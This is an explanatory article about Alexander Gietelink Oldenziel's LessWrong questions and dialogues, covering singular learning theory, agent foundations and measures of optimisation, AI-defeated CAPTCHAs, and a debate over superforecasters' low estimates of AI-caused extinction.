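# Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel's questions to LessWrong on alignment theory, agency and AI progress

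## Who is asking, and what he has asked

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. He writes on LessWrong, a public forum on reasoning and AI risk where much alignment theory first appears. Some of his posts there are questions, which cover the direction of his own field, the odds of an AI catastrophe, the physics of the brain and, in one case, whether to stock up on Gmail accounts.

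He has worked mostly through two organisations, Timaeus and Iliad. Timaeus is a research group that uses singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models such as neural networks learn, to work on alignment. He co-wrote its hiring notice of July 2024 and its review of that year. Iliad began as a conference. Ammann and Gietelink Oldenziel (2024), in *Announcing ILIAD*, invited researchers to meet in Berkeley at the end of August 2024. The programme ranged from singular learning theory to computational mechanics, the study of what a system must keep track of in order to predict a process. *Announcing ILIAD2* (2025) announced a second meeting at the same venue a year later. *Announcing: ILIADIII* described a third, planned for 3–7 August 2026, with 150 to 200 people who would propose and lead the sessions themselves.

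By 2026 Iliad had grown into a nonprofit with a teaching arm, and most of his organising work now seems to be there. Half of the twelve posts he put his name to between January and 1 October 2026 are about its conference, courses or fellowships. *Announcing: Iliad's Fall 2026 Programs* describes Iliad as "an umbrella organization for applied math for AI alignment" and says it will select applicants on "estimated mathematical strength". Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, reported in June that Timaeus had joined researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team to form a new nonprofit, Sequent. The Timaeus people listed in *Sequent*, the new group's announcement, are Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi.

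### The theory he works on

UK AISI (the same institute, a government body) describes alignment research as the study of how to build AI that follows human intent without harmful side effects and that people can still oversee and control. Researchers can approach this by experiment, training a model, testing how it behaves and adjusting the training. Sequent's founders think that is not enough. In remarks Clark quotes, they say the experimental programmes at AI companies are unlikely to give anyone confidence, before a superintelligent system is trained, that things will go well. Ideally a proof of safety would come first, though they concede that the world will probably have to settle for much less. That ideal explains why a mathematician might see alignment as a problem for him to work on.

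Agent foundations is the part of this work that seeks mathematical definitions and theorems about agents, goals, optimisation and decisions. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the kind of problem it studies. Traditional models of rational action separate the agent from its environment. A chess program fits these models because its own code is not on the board, but a robot in a laboratory is part of the world it reasons about. The robot cannot hold a complete model of that world, because the model would have to include the robot's own mind. It may meet copies of itself, or other agents that can predict it by reading its code. It may also be able to rewrite that code, in which case it needs some reason to trust what it will become. The standard theory of rational choice offers little help with these problems.

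Singular learning theory starts from the fact that in many models, different parameters give the same function. For example, suppose a toy model has two parameters, a and b, and outputs a·b·x for an input x. If the right output is always zero, every pair with a = 0 or b = 0 fits perfectly, so the perfect parameters form a cross. Classical theory assumes that they form a single point with a bowl-shaped error surface around it. On that assumption, the complexity penalty for a Bayesian learner with n data points is about (d/2) log n, where d is the number of parameters, which comes to log n for this model.

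Sumio Watanabe, the mathematician who developed the singular theory, showed that the penalty in general is about λ log n, where λ describes how fast the region of nearly perfect parameters shrinks as one demands a better fit. For the toy model, λ is 1/2, so the leading penalty is half of what the classical formula gives. Neural networks have a lot of this kind of redundancy, so a network's effective complexity can be far lower than its parameter count.

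In a comment on another researcher's post, Gietelink Oldenziel concluded from this that classical learning theory "is flawed and predicts that neural networks should overfit when they ...". A model overfits when it memorises its training data and then does badly on new data. He called the singular theory "the correct way to understand this". This goes somewhat further than Watanabe's theorem, which concerns a Bayesian learner that weighs up all parameters at once, with plenty of data. Developers train networks by gradient descent, which follows a single path through the parameters, and how well the theorem describes such training is a research question.

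In October 2026 Gietelink Oldenziel published a comparison of Timaeus with Simplex, a group whose work is based on computational mechanics, because people kept asking him how the two differ. He wrote that both take their mathematics from a "bearded ur-figure", Watanabe for Timaeus and the physicist James Crutchfield for Simplex.

### How a question works on LessWrong

LessWrong lets an author publish a post as a question, which the site marks with "[Question]" before the title. Readers can only comment on an ordinary post, but they can also submit answers to a question. An answer tries to settle the question, and the site groups answers separately, where readers vote them up or down. Comments are for anything else, such as asking what the author meant, disputing the premise or criticizing an answer.

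Many ordinary posts also have questions as titles, so they are easy to confuse with question posts. A late 2022 listing on GreaterWrong (2022), an alternative site for reading LessWrong, shows "What videos should Rational Animations make?" as an ordinary post and "Opinions on the sleep synaptic homeostasis hypothesis?" as one marked as a question. A post with a question as its title may also be an essay whose author already has the answer.

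Gietelink Oldenziel used the marked format only once between March 2023 and 1 October 2026, for the Gmail question. The table compares that post with his two posts from June 2024 onwards whose titles are questions. Points are the net total of readers' votes, with established users' votes counting for more. The Gmail post's figures are from April 2025, and the others are from mid-October 2026.

| Date | Title | Kind | Points | Comments |
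|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March 2023 | Hoarding Gmail-accounts in a post-CAPTCHA world? | Marked question | 7 | 3 |
| 15 April 2026 | What is the Iliad Intensive? | Question title, with co-authors | 98 | 25 |
| 1 October 2026 | How many AI agents are running unattended right now? | Question title | 95 | 0 |

Between the dates in the first two rows, he also asked what researchers in agent foundations should work on next and whether extreme probabilities of AI catastrophe can be justified, and he offered a cash prize for checking claims about the brain's energy efficiency.

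A count of Gietelink Oldenziel's posts will miss many of his questions, because he says on his profile that most of his writing is in his shortforms. A shortform is a running thread under a user's name for notes too short to be posts. LessWrong stores each note as a comment, so none of them appears in a list of his posts. Of the twenty posts listed from June 2024 to October 2026, he wrote six alone, and most of the others advertise a conference, a course or a job. He is probably more a theorist than an organiser, though someone who saw only that list would conclude the opposite.

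He also asks questions under other people's posts, sometimes to better effect than in his own. Lists of question posts leave these out, including one that drew a useful answer from the researcher David Reber. In a discussion of finite factored sets, Scott Garrabrant's framework for reasoning about cause and time without choosing the variables in advance, Reber had linked to academic work on causality. Gietelink Oldenziel took this to mean that existing work already covered the framework. He had skimmed the link and found only the usual theory of causality associated with Judea Pearl, so he asked for the specific page. Reber replied that he was making a narrower claim. The two approaches differ, but both ask how to reason about causality when nobody has fixed the variables, and hundreds of academics were already working on that. He thought people who had not read their work were unlikely to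 come up with anything new.

### The Gmail question

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle, traditionally a line of distorted letters, meant to be solvable by people but not by software. Websites use them at sign-up to stop scripts from registering thousands of free accounts. In *Hoarding Gmail-accounts in a post-CAPTCHA world?* Gietelink Oldenziel pointed out that these puzzles had been getting harder, and predicted that despite this, multimodal AI, which handles images as well as text, might soon pass them.

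He thought that, as a result, easy sign-up and free accounts might give way to cumbersome checks. He expected sites to tie accounts to real-world identity, making the internet less anonymous, and saw online identities already gathering around Google accounts. He also thought many of the security procedures banks use were no longer safe against AI. More speculatively, he suggested that accounts from before 2023 might become valuable, presumably because their age would be evidence that a human had opened them. He asked whether to stock up on them and how to prepare more generally.

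The post drew three replies, which challenged the investment advice but did not dispute that AI would beat the puzzles. The first pointed out that hiring people in poor countries to fill in CAPTCHAs was already very easy. The Register (2008) reported that Gmail's share of spam had doubled in a month, from 1.3 to 2.6 per cent, and that many in the security business suspected automated tools of opening the accounts. Brad Taylor, a software engineer at Google, disagreed because the company's internal evidence suggested that low-paid workers were signing up by hand. If he was right, CAPTCHAs had never kept spammers out altogether. They had made each account cost money, and AI that solves them would only lower that cost.

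The same commenter noted that many services, including Facebook, already ask for a mobile phone number, which is often enough of a link to the real world. The commenter would not want to register a thousand Google accounts anyway, because Google might take the owner for a spammer and cut off access.

The second reply is the strongest objection to the hoarding plan. Google can verify accounts that already exist. It might well leave reputable ones alone and ask for a phone number or other proof of identity only where the owner had basically never used the account. Hoarded accounts would fall into that group unless someone kept them looking used, and doing that for a hundred accounts over several years would take real work.

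According to the third reply, Google would sell accounts itself if they ever became worth much. That isn't quite right as stated, because Google can't go back and open an account in 2022. But Google decides how much an account's age counts, and it could sell some other proof of trustworthiness that served the same purpose, so it largely controls the price of an old account.

Gietelink Oldenziel was right about the general direction. Axios' *The bot population bomb* (2026) reported in February that bots' share of web traffic had grown rapidly in 2025 and was expected to keep growing as AI agents take on more tasks. It quoted the investor and engineer Rohit Krishnan, who contrasted the world's eight billion humans with the "trillion agents" that he said serious use would soon produce. But traffic is only indirect evidence about CAPTCHAs, because a bot that reads public pages never encounters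 a sign-up form, and an agent that works through its owner's account does not need to pass for a person.

That second kind of bot raises a problem that neither the question nor the replies mentioned. In 2023, everyone in the thread assumed that a site wants to let humans in and keep machines out. Once ordinary customers send software to shop for them, a test that detects only whether a human is present will block that software along with spammers. The site needs to know who is responsible for the visitor. A phone number helps somewhat with that, which distorted letters never did, so the first reply may have been closer to the eventual answer than its writer had reason to think.

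### The two question titles of 2026

"What is the Iliad Intensive?" is a rhetorical question that the post goes on to answer. The post is also listed among David Udell's, and it appeared almost two months after Iliad first announced the course alongside a fellowship. It calls a fellowship "a well-understood unit", but the Intensive evidently needed more explaining. The Intensive is a full-time, month-long course in alignment, repeated every second month, for people with a strong background in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science.

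"How many AI agents are running unattended right now?" is closer to a real inquiry, and it starts from the same eight billion humans as Krishnan's remark. Gietelink Oldenziel asks how many "digital minds" are alive alongside them, and defines a digital mind as an AI agent that runs continuously, without human intervention, for longer than a set time. The definition is useful because one could in principle count such agents without first settling whether software has a mind in any richer sense. But the count depends heavily on the time he sets and on what qualifies as intervention. An agent that stops once a day for a person to click "continue" may do the same work as one that never stops, but only the second would be counted. The post received 95 points and no comments in its first two weeks.

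## What agent foundations should work on next

In his earlier comments on LessWrong, Gietelink Oldenziel wondered why so little work on agent foundations happened outside the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where much of the subject began. Money didn't seem to explain it, since people in the field kept hearing that funding was almost limitless. He guessed that MIRI had not brought in more people because its atmosphere was somewhat anti-academic, and perhaps because its staff felt that it already had the smartest people and that teaching newcomers would take too long. He also knew a number of people who wanted to contribute but felt adrift, which he thought wasted their talent.

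He returned to the problem on 30 November 2023 in *What's next for the field of agent foundations*, a dialogue with Nora Ammann and Matt MacDermott rather than a post marked as a question. It received 59 points and 23 comments. The three assumed the field was worth having and discussed how to strengthen it. They used "agent foundations" to mean something broader than MIRI's older work, which drew mostly on decision theory and logic.

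### What the three proposed

MacDermott asked whether the field should stay idiosyncratic or become more like an ordinary academic discipline. He began with why agency is worth studying. Most accounts of how AI could go wrong involve agents pursuing goals people don't want them to, and the existing mathematics of agency is not much use for understanding or preventing that. He thought better mathematics could be found, mainly because so few people had looked for it. He expected this last step to be the controversial one, and it is the weakest. A shortage of failed attempts is only slight evidence that the next attempt will succeed, though it does support his conclusion that many people with different expertise should try.

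Gietelink Oldenziel thought much of scientific progress comes from "pockets of deep expertise", small groups that build up very specific knowledge over many years. Outsiders have trouble telling a good group from a fraudulent or misguided one, partly because even a good one may solve three parts of a problem and get stuck on the fourth. He estimated that 90 to 95 per cent of academic science is irrelevant or otherwise bad, and called that conservative. He gave no source for the figure, but his argument depends only on the weaker claim that the value of research is very uneven and hard to see from outside. He advised investing like a venture capitalist, in a broad range of highly specific bets.

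Ammann also wanted a range of approaches, for a different reason. Every theory leaves out some detail, and agency is so messy that nobody knows in advance which details are safe to omit. Researchers whose theories leave out different things can correct each other, but only if they talk. So she wanted varied methods, a fairly narrow set of shared questions, and close contact with applied work such as interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks.

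She then asked what the others would do with $500,000 and two capable full-time staff. MacDermott proposed a "reverse MATS". In MATS, senior alignment researchers mentor newcomers. He would instead send junior people who have read a lot about alignment to assist established researchers in fields like information theory or complexity science, and each pair would look for a connection to alignment. The junior partner would catch mistakes that are obvious to anyone who reads LessWrong, such as assuming that a trained model's goal is whatever its training rewarded and building a research programme on that assumption.

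Ammann agreed about the problem but doubted that junior mentors should be the centre of the solution. She thought it mattered more to present the questions so that experts could see where their knowledge applied, and to find those experts through workshops and personal networks. She had also seen people become absorbed in the puzzles of agency without connecting them to AI risk. MacDermott conceded that "alignment theory" might be a better topic to offer academics than agency. His one example of a successful recruit was Daniel Murfet, the mathematician now at Sequent. But he believed Murfet already worked in a related area and had some interest in alignment, so the case is little evidence of whether cold approaches work.

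Gietelink Oldenziel wanted to recruit researchers who really care about alignment, think experiments alone cannot guarantee safety, and accept that large language models matter. He found the last quality surprisingly rare in AI departments. He also thought money would not win academics over. In his view, they have to believe that a problem is tractable and interesting and, above all, that the particular methods they have spent years learning will work on it. MacDermott had suggested an introductory course, and Gietelink Oldenziel compared its purpose to the influence of Euclid's *Elements*. Hardly anyone applies the book directly, he said, but Descartes, Newton and Kant took from it an idea of what progress by proof could look like. The Iliad Intensive is fairly close to the course he had in mind.

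### What readers objected to

The sharpest criticism came from a reader who was disappointed that the three had talked about mentorship and grants while "no one is actually looking at the technical problems". The reader argued that a field becomes established when people agree on which problems matter, try many approaches, and find one that solves several of them. The reader thought it needlessly helpless to recruit strangers and hope they bring their own agendas. One participant agreed, and explained that they had been trying out LessWrong's new dialogue feature and had mostly concluded that it wasn't worth the effort.

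Another reader of *What's next for the field of agent foundations* disagreed with Ammann's worry about people getting lost in puzzles, and wanted more such people. They argued that nobody yet knows what the basic concepts of agency are, so starting from a fixed goal in alignment may push everyone towards the same wrong concepts. They cited Darwin, Faraday and Shannon, who all explored without a clear path to an application, but all three succeeded. Gietelink Oldenziel's estimate of academia implies that most people who follow their curiosity find nothing useful, and the examples don't help identify the exceptions.

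He also said in the dialogue that young alignment researchers waste much of their talent reinventing the wheel. David Reber made a similar complaint about work on finite factored sets, Garrabrant's framework. The document he had linked was an introductory survey of causal representation learning. Older methods start from a list of variables, such as smoking and cancer, and try to work out which causes which. Causal representation learning starts from raw data, such as the pixels of a video, and has to find the variables as well.

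Garrabrant's framework approaches this by considering every variable that can be defined from the data. Suppose a sender transmits a 1 with probability 0.3 and a 0 otherwise, and the line flips each bit with probability 0.1. The sent and received bits are correlated, but the correlation alone doesn't show which came first. A table of the two bits also defines a third variable, whether they differ. This error rate is 10 per cent whichever bit was sent, but a received 1 is wrong about 21 per cent of the time and a received 0 about 5 per cent. The sent bit is independent of the error and the received bit isn't, so the framework places the sent bit earlier, assuming the independence isn't a coincidence. Someone using the older methods could reach the same answer, but would first have to think of adding the error as a variable.

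Reber had seen no mention of the academic work in any post on Garrabrant's framework. That is a fair criticism of how the posts were researched, but it leaves open whether the framework is new.

### How to measure optimisation

The reader who wanted technical problems could have found such a problem in two posts that Gietelink Oldenziel and MacDermott published earlier in 2023. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* asks whether someone could do for optimisation what Claude Shannon did for information when he turned a vague idea into a quantity measured in bits. Such a measure would put a number on how strongly a process pushes the world towards outcomes that rank high on some preference.

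Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had proposed such a measure. The score is minus log2 of the share of all possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one reached. If that share is 1 in 1,024, the score is 10 bits. Gietelink Oldenziel and MacDermott weight outcomes by their probability under a default, meaning what would happen if the agent did nothing or took some standard action. A score of 10 bits then means the default had a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing at least as well. An action with several possible outcomes gets the average of their scores.

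The measure uses only the order of the outcomes, so it can give a higher score to an action that is worth less on average. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely by default and worth 0, 0.9 and 1. An action that guarantees the outcome worth 0.9 scores log2(3/2), or about 0.58 bits. A coin toss between the best and worst outcomes scores about 0.79 bits, although it is worth only 0.5 on average.

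The obvious remedy is to use utilities, numbers that represent how much better one outcome is than another. Like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, utility has no natural zero or unit. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, leaves the preferences unchanged, so a sound measure should give the same result after either change.

The authors tried measuring each utility from the worst possible outcome, then taking the share of the default's expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached. This removes the arbitrary zero and unit but gives the worst outcome far too much influence. With four equally likely outcomes worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, reaching the best scores 1 bit because it supplies half of the total. Adding an outcome worth −1,000 that never happens raises the score to almost 2 bits. The authors thought such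 an addition could push the score arbitrarily low. Under their verbal definition, the score instead tends towards Yudkowsky's as the added outcome gets worse. In either case, the score depends on an outcome that has no chance of occurring.

They also examined a result by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who showed that maximising expected utility is equivalent to minimising the expected length of a description of the outcome. The code used for these descriptions makes them shorter for better outcomes, and each extra unit of utility saves exactly one bit. These "bits" are therefore just units of utility, and doubling all the utilities doubles the number of bits saved.

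### The impossibility result

In the second post, *Optimisation Measures*, Gietelink Oldenziel and MacDermott listed what they wanted from a measure. Write p for the default distribution over outcomes, q for the distribution that an action produces, u for the utility function, and U(q) for the expected utility of q. They had six formal conditions:

- Continuity: a small change in p, q or u makes only a small change in the score.
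- Positive scaling: multiplying u by a positive number leaves the score alone.
- Translation: adding a constant to u leaves the score alone.
- Zero for unchanged expected utility: if U(q) = U(p), the score is 0.
- Strict monotonicity: a distribution with higher expected utility gets a higher score.
- Convex-linearity: a random mixture of two distributions scores the weighted average of their scores.

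They added an informal condition, that the measure be "interesting and not weird". In particular, it should not just repeat expected utility.

The six formal conditions permit little else. Convex-linearity means the score of q must be an average of separate scores for the individual outcomes. Strict monotonicity means those scores rank every gamble exactly as u does, so by a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern they are a rescaled and shifted copy of u. The zero condition fixes the shift. The score must therefore be c × (U(q) − U(p)), the gain in expected utility multiplied by a positive factor c that can depend on p and u but not on q. For instance, the unit could be the utility gap between two fixed outcomes.

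So the impossibility in the post's title is partly a judgement about what counts as interesting. The post acknowledges that a cleverly chosen c might still produce something interesting, but calls the theorem "moderately strong evidence" against this. A stricter conflict also arises if one allows a utility function that values every outcome equally. Shrinking any utility function towards that one doesn't change its score, so continuity would force every score to be zero.

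Garrabrant suggested giving up convex-linearity. His measure scores an action by the smallest disturbance to the world that would have achieved at least as good a result. The post measures disturbance, whatever the action's purpose, as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the default distribution p, which for a distribution r is the sum over outcomes of r(x) log2(r(x)/p(x)). If an action makes things worse, its score is minus the least disturbance needed to get back to something as good as the default.

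Garrabrant's measure gives 10 bits to an agent that finds the single good outcome among 1,024 equally likely ones, as Yudkowsky's does. If the agent tosses a coin and acts only on heads, convex-linearity would require 5 bits, but Garrabrant's measure gives about 4. It reportedly meets the other five conditions. However, the scores of single outcomes no longer average to the score of the whole, so the analogy with Shannon holds only partly.

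Readers also questioned the conditions themselves. One asked why getting away with a robbery should count as less optimisation than taking a menial job that happens to pay more. The reply was that perhaps only useful optimisation deserves credit. *How to measure optimisation power*, another LessWrong post, makes the related safety point that we need not fear an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than a human's but barely better. People want "optimisation" to cover both how hard a solution is to find and how much benefit it brings, which are different quantities.

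Choosing the default, meaning what would probably happen anyway, is a bigger problem. One commenter observed that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the score depends heavily on this choice. Finding the right default may be the largest part of explaining what makes a task hard, and the measure doesn't provide a way to do it.

The authors had doubts too. They thought that utility functions might already be the right concept, or that the right one might have nothing to do with utility. They also suspected that the analogy with Shannon might put "form over substance", and that such a search needs a clear use to guide it. They did not plan to continue, but they recommended studying sequences of actions, where the scores of independent steps should add up.

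### Whether the field produces anything

*Agent foundations*, subtitled "not really math, not really science", describes two familiar standards for research. A scientific theory should explain existing observations and predict new ones. Mathematics derives theorems from axioms and doesn't need to describe anything real. The optimisation posts do badly by both standards. No experiment could refute convex-linearity, and the theorem is too easy to interest many mathematicians for its own sake. The theorem's value depends on whether its conditions capture something important about optimisation, which neither standard tests.

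In the comments on the 2023 dialogue, defenders of agent foundations said that critics expect the wrong thing from it. One compared it to climate science. People may become climate scientists to reduce the harm from climate change, but they spend their days studying how the climate behaves, and no journal would reject their papers for failing to cut emissions. The commenter thought agent foundations researchers should likewise study how goals work, how stable they are and how easily they can change. Another commenter likened the field to non-Euclidean geometry because it studies a strange world where agents know their own source code and can predict each other perfectly. One reply compared such idealisations to the frictionless surfaces of introductory physics, and another said that a major goal of the field was to do without them.

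This answers the objection that the work is too remote from applications, but it is a weaker answer to the objection that nobody can test it. Climate scientists can check their models against measurements, and Newton's idealised mechanics predicted the orbits of real planets. Shannon's definition of information caught on because engineers could use it to work out how far a message could be compressed, and no measure of optimisation has yet proved comparably useful. The defenders' best prospect is probably the question about goals. AI agents are now common, so a theory of when their goals stay stable under further training would make predictions that someone could check.

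AI systems that prove research-level theorems shift researchers' work from proving theorems towards choosing definitions. In 2023 a commenter on the dialogue explained some researchers' dislike of large language models by comparing it to mathematicians' dismay at the computer proof of the four colour theorem, and asked readers to imagine the same happening to hundreds of important problems. Agent foundations has less to lose from this than most of mathematics, because its proofs were seldom the hard part. An AI could test a proposed list of conditions in minutes and look for a measure that satisfies them. It could also catch slips like the one a reader found in the proof of the main theorem, where adding a constant to the utilities changed a formula. But someone still has to decide which conditions are worth imposing, and the authors found "interesting" the hardest condition to formalise.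 Easier proofs could even make matters worse by filling the field with correct theorems about definitions that nobody needs.

Resolution, formerly Sequent, wants to automate alignment research more broadly. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* in 2026 that this plan increasingly worried him, because a system that automates alignment research is very similar to one that automates work on AI capabilities. By his account, Resolution had offered him a job in agent foundations and then withdrawn it, fearing that his public political opinions would make it harder to hire others. This gives him a personal reason to be critical, though he says he had already raised his concern about automation during the interviews. He still respected the group for taking seriously the idea that deep theories of intelligence are waiting to be discovered.

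Commenting on a proposed fellowship on the funding site Manifund, Ngo said that a lot of progress could still be made in agent foundations. He advised the organisers to show people why alignment is interesting rather than persuade them that it is hard, which is close to Gietelink Oldenziel's view of how to win over academics. Ngo has also funded the field. In *My 2025 donations so far* (2025) he listed a grant to Gietelink Oldenziel among gifts totalling about $460,000. He was still excited about that grant but had become a bit more sceptical of conferences and workshops in general. There were so many that he wondered whether people got anything out of them or mainly went to feel high-status. He worried less about agent foundations conferences, which seems reasonable because people hoping to join the field had told Gietelink Oldenziel that they could not find a way in.

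## Whether extreme probabilities of AI catastrophe can be justified

P(doom) is a person's probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Gietelink Oldenziel discussed it on 19 March 2024 in *Are extreme probabilities for P(doom) epistemically justifed?*, which was another dialogue rather than a marked question and received 20 points and 12 comments. He argued that very low estimates are overconfident, while his partner defended the superforecasters who had made them. Superforecasters, whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock made famous, are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments.

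They discussed two estimates. In a tournament on existential risks, superforecasters had put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at about 0.4 per cent. The other figure, 0.12 per cent, came from a study that the Forecasting Research Institute had released eight days before the dialogue. Gietelink Oldenziel said he had not read the study and asked for a link, but he already thought such numbers "unseriously low".

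He never defined "extreme", but he said he gives roughly 0.1 to 1 per cent credence to aliens, conspiracy theories and the possibility that he is secretly mentally ill, all of which he would normally just say he doesn't believe. By that standard, an estimate below about 1 per cent is extreme. Presumably one above 99 per cent is too, though the dialogue hardly discusses such high estimates.

His partner pointed out that the 0.12 per cent study had deliberately chosen forecasters who were sceptical of AI extinction and experts who were worried about it. That makes it a poor guide to what superforecasters in general think, so the 0.4 per cent figure is the better one to debate. The study is more useful for understanding why people disagree. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024) reported that neither group moved much towards the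 other, and that they stayed roughly 20 percentage points apart on existential catastrophe by 2100. When asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of harms, including major population decline and very low well-being, the sceptics gave a median of 30 per cent and the worried group 40 per cent. This suggests that the groups disagree more about how soon the harm would come and how severe it would be than about whether AI is dangerous at all.

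### Whether superforecasters deserve the trust

The partner argued that superforecasters have an excellent record of turning evidence into probabilities, that this skill carries over to rare events, and that other people should therefore move their own estimates closer to the superforecasters'. The partner wanted to give superforecasters a lot of weight among several sources, without deferring to them entirely.

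Gietelink Oldenziel doubted that superforecasters' skill carries over to predicting extinction. Nobody can collect on a correct prediction of extinction, so the best strategy in a prediction market is to say 0 per cent whatever one believes. The partner replied that the forecasters were anonymous, had no money or even internet points at stake, and had probably treated the question like any other. This is a fair answer to the charge that they gamed the question, but it also weakens the case for trusting them, which rested partly on their having "skin in the game".

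He also thought that good short-range forecasters would predictably underestimate black swans, rare events with enormous consequences. Ignoring them brings a small benefit until one happens, which he compared to "picking up pennies in front of a steamroller". If a catastrophe has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, about nine decades in ten will pass without it. In those decades, a forecaster who says 0 every year will outscore one who correctly says 1 per cent, so a ten-year track record would usually favour the less accurate forecaster.

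The partner accepted that this might happen to a small degree, but argued that if the effect were strong, practised forecasters would do worse on long-range questions than people with no practice, which seemed implausible. It does seem implausible for long-range questions in general, but practice could help with most of them and still hurt with unprecedented disasters. Practised forecasters should also be compared with people who have studied AI, rather than with the general public. The partner mentioned that the average American thinks about 30 per cent of the population is Jewish, but nobody in the dialogue proposed deferring to the average American about AI.

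In the comments, one reader expected that the superforecasters had not looked into the detailed arguments and would raise their estimates if they did. Another replied that experts would then regularly beat superforecasters, when the reverse is typically true. A third asked for evidence of this, and said that two years earlier the evidence had been sparse and had suggested that the two groups were about equally accurate. If they are, their track records give little reason to prefer superforecasters to experts, even on ordinary questions.

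Another commenter thought Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was a better reference point because it also has a track record and had scored higher on AI questions in the most relevant comparison the commenter knew of. Metaculus users gave higher probabilities of doom than superforecasters did, though the Metaculus answers to different extinction questions were inconsistent. The commenter had also examined one section of the institute's studies closely and found the question so ambiguous that wording alone might explain up to a tenfold difference in the answers.

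### What past events say about a first time

Gietelink Oldenziel found it suspicious that superforecasters gave low probabilities for every kind of extinction risk. His partner did not, because there is some evidence on most of them: the history of natural pandemics, deaths from war and terrorism, the absence of nuclear launches, and a lot of climate data.

The partner also cited government bonds. People who expect the world to end have less reason to save, so they should demand a higher return for lending, yet American and Swiss bonds had at times traded at negative real interest rates. These rates are weak evidence about risks of the size in dispute. An extinction risk of 10 per cent over ten years is about 1 per cent a year, which would add about one percentage point to real rates. A risk of 0.4 per cent by 2100 would add about 0.005 points. Rates move by a point for many other reasons,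 and they depend on the beliefs of investors, including those who have never thought about AI.

Gietelink Oldenziel's deeper objection was to extrapolation itself. He said that the history of the earth is far from IID (independent draws from one fixed distribution), so patterns in one period are only a limited guide to the next. His partner in the discussion drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that if each period depends on the one before, trends should persist and extrapolation should work better. Both can be right, because a series can fail to be IID in two ways. Today's temperature depends on yesterday's, which helps a forecaster. But a river's flow follows different rules after a dam bursts, so a long record from before the burst is not much help. The participants did not separate these cases, and the dispute about AI is largely over which of them applies.

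His example of a broken trend was the atomic bomb, which nobody could have predicted by extrapolating the power of chemical explosives. The partner recalled that AI Impacts, a research group, had studied about 35 technologies for such breaks and found only this one. Gietelink Oldenziel accepted that breaks are rare, "1/35 if you will". The partner noted that this was close to the 2.13 per cent probability that the tournament's forecasters gave for AI killing at least a tenth of humanity. The match is probably a coincidence, since most breaks in a trend kill nobody. One case in 35 is also compatible with a true rate of breaks anywhere from under 0.1 to about 15 per cent.

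He preferred to reason from mechanisms, which he thought could give a more reliable lower bound on the probability of a disaster. He imagined a terrorist group, dictator or great power releasing an engineered virus that spreads like measles and, after a long incubation, kills more than 10 per cent of those infected. He put the probability of this at more than 1 to 5 per cent in the next hundred years and said that no data on interest rates or past terrorism would persuade him otherwise. But a scenario gives a lower bound only if one can set a lower bound on the probability of each step, and he didn't try to do so. The outcome he described also isn't extinction. If a virus infected everyone and killed a tenth, more than seven billion people would survive, so one can accept both his estimate and the superforecasters'.

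In the comments, a reader suggested that people worried about AI should use forecasters' own methods, collecting possible base rates and arguing for the most relevant. Someone replied that extinction has no base rate. Another reader listed candidates, including the dominance of *Homo sapiens* over other hominids, the effect of new technologies on the animals they replaced, and the eradication of smallpox. The hominid case suggests that a more intelligent newcomer is very dangerous to the incumbents, while the record of ordinary inventions suggests almost no danger, so choosing between them requires already having a view of what AI is.

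### How much room to leave for error

Gietelink Oldenziel's argument about error applies equally to very high and very low estimates. He accepted that a chain of reasoning can lead to an extreme probability, but argued that this figure holds only if the reasoning is sound and hasn't missed some large factor. An overall estimate has to include the chance that the reasoning is flawed.

Suppose an analysis puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent, but there is a 5 per cent chance that the analysis is badly wrong, in which case the risk is 20 per cent. The overall risk is then about 1.1 per cent, nearly all of it from the possibility of error. If an analysis instead puts the risk at 99 per cent, with a 10 per cent chance that it is badly wrong, and the risk is 50 per cent if it is, the overall risk is about 94 per cent.

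This argument works better against an estimate of 99 per cent than against one of 0.4 per cent, because the result depends heavily on the fallback figure. Someone who thinks extinction unlikely on almost any theory might use a fallback of 1 per cent instead of 20, which lowers the first total to about 0.15 per cent. Without some limit on the fallback, the argument would also give a noticeable probability to every disaster anyone can describe.

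Another LessWrong user had asked nearly the same thing in 2023, in *How can one rationally have very high or very low probabilities*. Given the common view that alignment has no settled theory or methods, the user asked how anyone could be so sure of the outcome. One person answered by comparing humanity to a pilot who has lost every control except the throttle. The pilot can't predict the route but knows that the plane will come down and that few of the possible landings are good. A reader asked how the writer knew that humanity was in a plane rather than a ship, which just bobs about when it can't steer.

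Another respondent argued that most arrangements of the solar system's atoms are useless to people, so complete uncertainty about the future implies near-certain doom, but called this an oversimplification. A strong objection in the replies is that bad outcomes may vastly outnumber good ones, yet the combined probability of the bad ones could still be tiny.

The probability of catastrophe depends heavily on whether several things must go wrong or only one. If it takes six steps, each 90 per cent likely given those before it, the probability is 53 per cent. To reach 99 per cent, each step would have to be about 99.8 per cent likely. Very low probabilities are easier to reach, since six steps at 40 per cent each give 0.4 per cent without requiring confidence about any single step. But if any one of six routes would lead to catastrophe, and each has a 10 per cent chance given that the earlier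 ones have not happened, the total is 47 per cent.

A step thought necessary for catastrophe can also turn out to be easier than it looked. One respondent in 2023 predicted that language models would not acquire strategic thinking or mathematical reasoning, and said that without these they posed no extinction risk. AI systems now prove research-level theorems, so the prediction about mathematical reasoning was wrong.

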